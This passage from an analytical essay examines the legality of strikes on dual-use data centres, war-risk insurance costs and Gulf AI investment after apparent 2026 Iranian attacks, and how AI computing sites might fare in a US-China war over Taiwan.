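Lawyers disagree most about cloud sites that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective. In their view, if 5% of its servers work for an army and 95% for banks and hospitals, the attacker does not have to count the loss of the 95% as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count that loss. Under either view, the attacker must count deaths from a foreseeable failure of hospital systems, but not the inconvenience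 of a banking app outage.

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) concludes that the Iranian strikes on Amazon were probably war crimes. Just Security is more cautious because outsiders don't know what was running in the buildings or what Iran knew. If the sites did no military work and were not about to, the strikes were unlawful. Iran's stated reason weakens its legal case, since an attacker has to establish a building's military role before attacking it.

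The legal case for the later threats looks even weaker. The Guards named whole companies, and Zolfaghari referred to shareholders, but neither is part of the test. On the usual view, damage to an enemy's economy is not by itself a military advantage, so Rezaei's economic argument would also fail. The United States has long taken the broader view that exports funding a war can be targets, and Iran could try to use that reasoning against it.

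SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. This is better as a proposal than as a description of current law, under which a data centre that serves only an army is clearly a lawful target. SMEX also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming lawful targets.

The most obvious precaution is to separate military and civilian work. South Korea built a data centre just for defence, and Just Security reports that North Korean attacks on it in 2017 left civilian services unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon portable data centres that can be kept separate from civilian ones. Governments already have a legal duty to take such precautions where feasible.

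Separating military from civilian computing only helps if the attacker believes it has been done and cares about the difference. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a law institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know what a particular site supports. An enemy that wants to disrupt an army may leave a purely civilian site alone, but one that wants to frighten investors could find it just as attractive as a military one.

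### Insurance, investment and construction

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so an owner who wants war cover has to buy it separately. If a $10 billion data centre has a 5% chance each year of an attack that does $1 billion of damage, an insurer would have to charge $50 million a year to break even.

If the insurer covers ten such sites and attacks on them are independent, it will pay for four or more in about one year in a thousand. But if the 5% is the chance of a war in which the enemy hits all ten, the insurer will have to pay $10 billion in one go about once every twenty years. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve, so it will charge more or limit its cover. An owner with sites in one region faces the same problem if it goes without insurance.

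EnterpriseAM reported in late October that insurance costs in the Gulf had risen sharply, but that construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had continued without broad stoppages. Some projects were late, partly because the closure of Hormuz had delayed supplies and partly because builders worldwide wanted the same equipment.

G42's data-centre company still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE before the end of 2026, and Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November. But continued building is only modest evidence of confidence, because a company that has already signed contracts and poured foundations may lose more by stopping than by finishing.

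New commitments are more revealing. In September Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of investment in Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of this was new. Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centres, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment there. He also warned against blaming only the war, since investors were still waiting to see whether Gulf data centres would find enough customers.

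Protection adds to the cost. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that hardening was possible but made the economics of building in the Gulf "much more challenging". He had already opposed American AI data centres in the region before the war. Cheap power and access to advanced chips still attract developers, and for some may outweigh the extra cost.

Leeds Beckett University (2026) examines whether investors such as Amazon could get compensation for war damage. Investment treaties offer limited help because their clauses on war losses often promise a foreign company only the same treatment as local companies. If the host country does not compensate local companies, the foreign company may get nothing.

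### A war between the United States and China

No country has attacked data centres in a war between nuclear powers with large AI industries. What would happen to them in a war over Taiwan is therefore largely inference, even where the military evidence is fairly good:

| | Gulf in 2026 | War over Taiwan (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres within easy reach | Nearly all those in the Gulf | Those in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but few American ones |
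| Punishment still to fear | Less for Iran as the war went on | A great deal on both sides, including nuclear attack |
| Interceptors | Short after months of fighting | Probably much shorter |
| Replacement chips | Available, with delays | Very scarce if Taiwan's exports stop |

For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS ran a war game 24 times to simulate a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion usually failed, but the United States lost hundreds of aircraft, mostly on the ground at bases in the region, and used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. These results suggest that air bases would need every available interceptor and that commanders would have few long-range missiles to spare for other targets, although neither result concerns data centres.

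The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles. If the United States fired two interceptors at each incoming missile, the American Patriot and THAAD stocks that CSIS estimated in August could engage at most about 550 missiles. This comparison leaves out ship-launched interceptors, allied stocks and any missiles that the United States destroyed before launch, but it assumes that every interceptor is in the right place. Data centres in Japan or Taiwan would probably have to rely on concrete, spare equipment and backup copies abroad.

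Most American AI campuses are thousands of kilometres from China. China would need some of its longest-range missiles to hit one, and the United States might mistake their launch for the start of a nuclear attack. Both governments would still have intact cities and power grids to lose, so the threat of retaliation could restrain them far more than it restrained Iran. Sabotage and drones launched from inside the United States are more likely dangers. Ukraine launched drones from inside Russia against Russian air bases in 2025.

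UNIDIR warns that armed forces can use cloud computing in neutral states, and that an enemy may then feel compelled to strike there. If the American military used a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf, the site could face this risk even if the host country stayed out of the war. The host government could reduce the risk by banning military use of its data centres, but China would have to believe that the ban was real.

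AI computing could become a more important target if the war lasted. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a rivalry in which each country tries to increase its own computing power and damage the other's by attacking chips, electricity, water or skilled staff. The model is qualitative, so it can't show how likely such attacks are.

If Taiwan's factories stopped exporting, neither side could easily replace lost chips. A campus that normally takes two years to rebuild might then stay offline for the rest of the war, so intact campuses would become more valuable to their owners and more tempting to the enemy. An American owner would probably gain more from good guards, drone nets and a second site with its own power than from waiting for a Patriot battery that the armed forces need in Japan.
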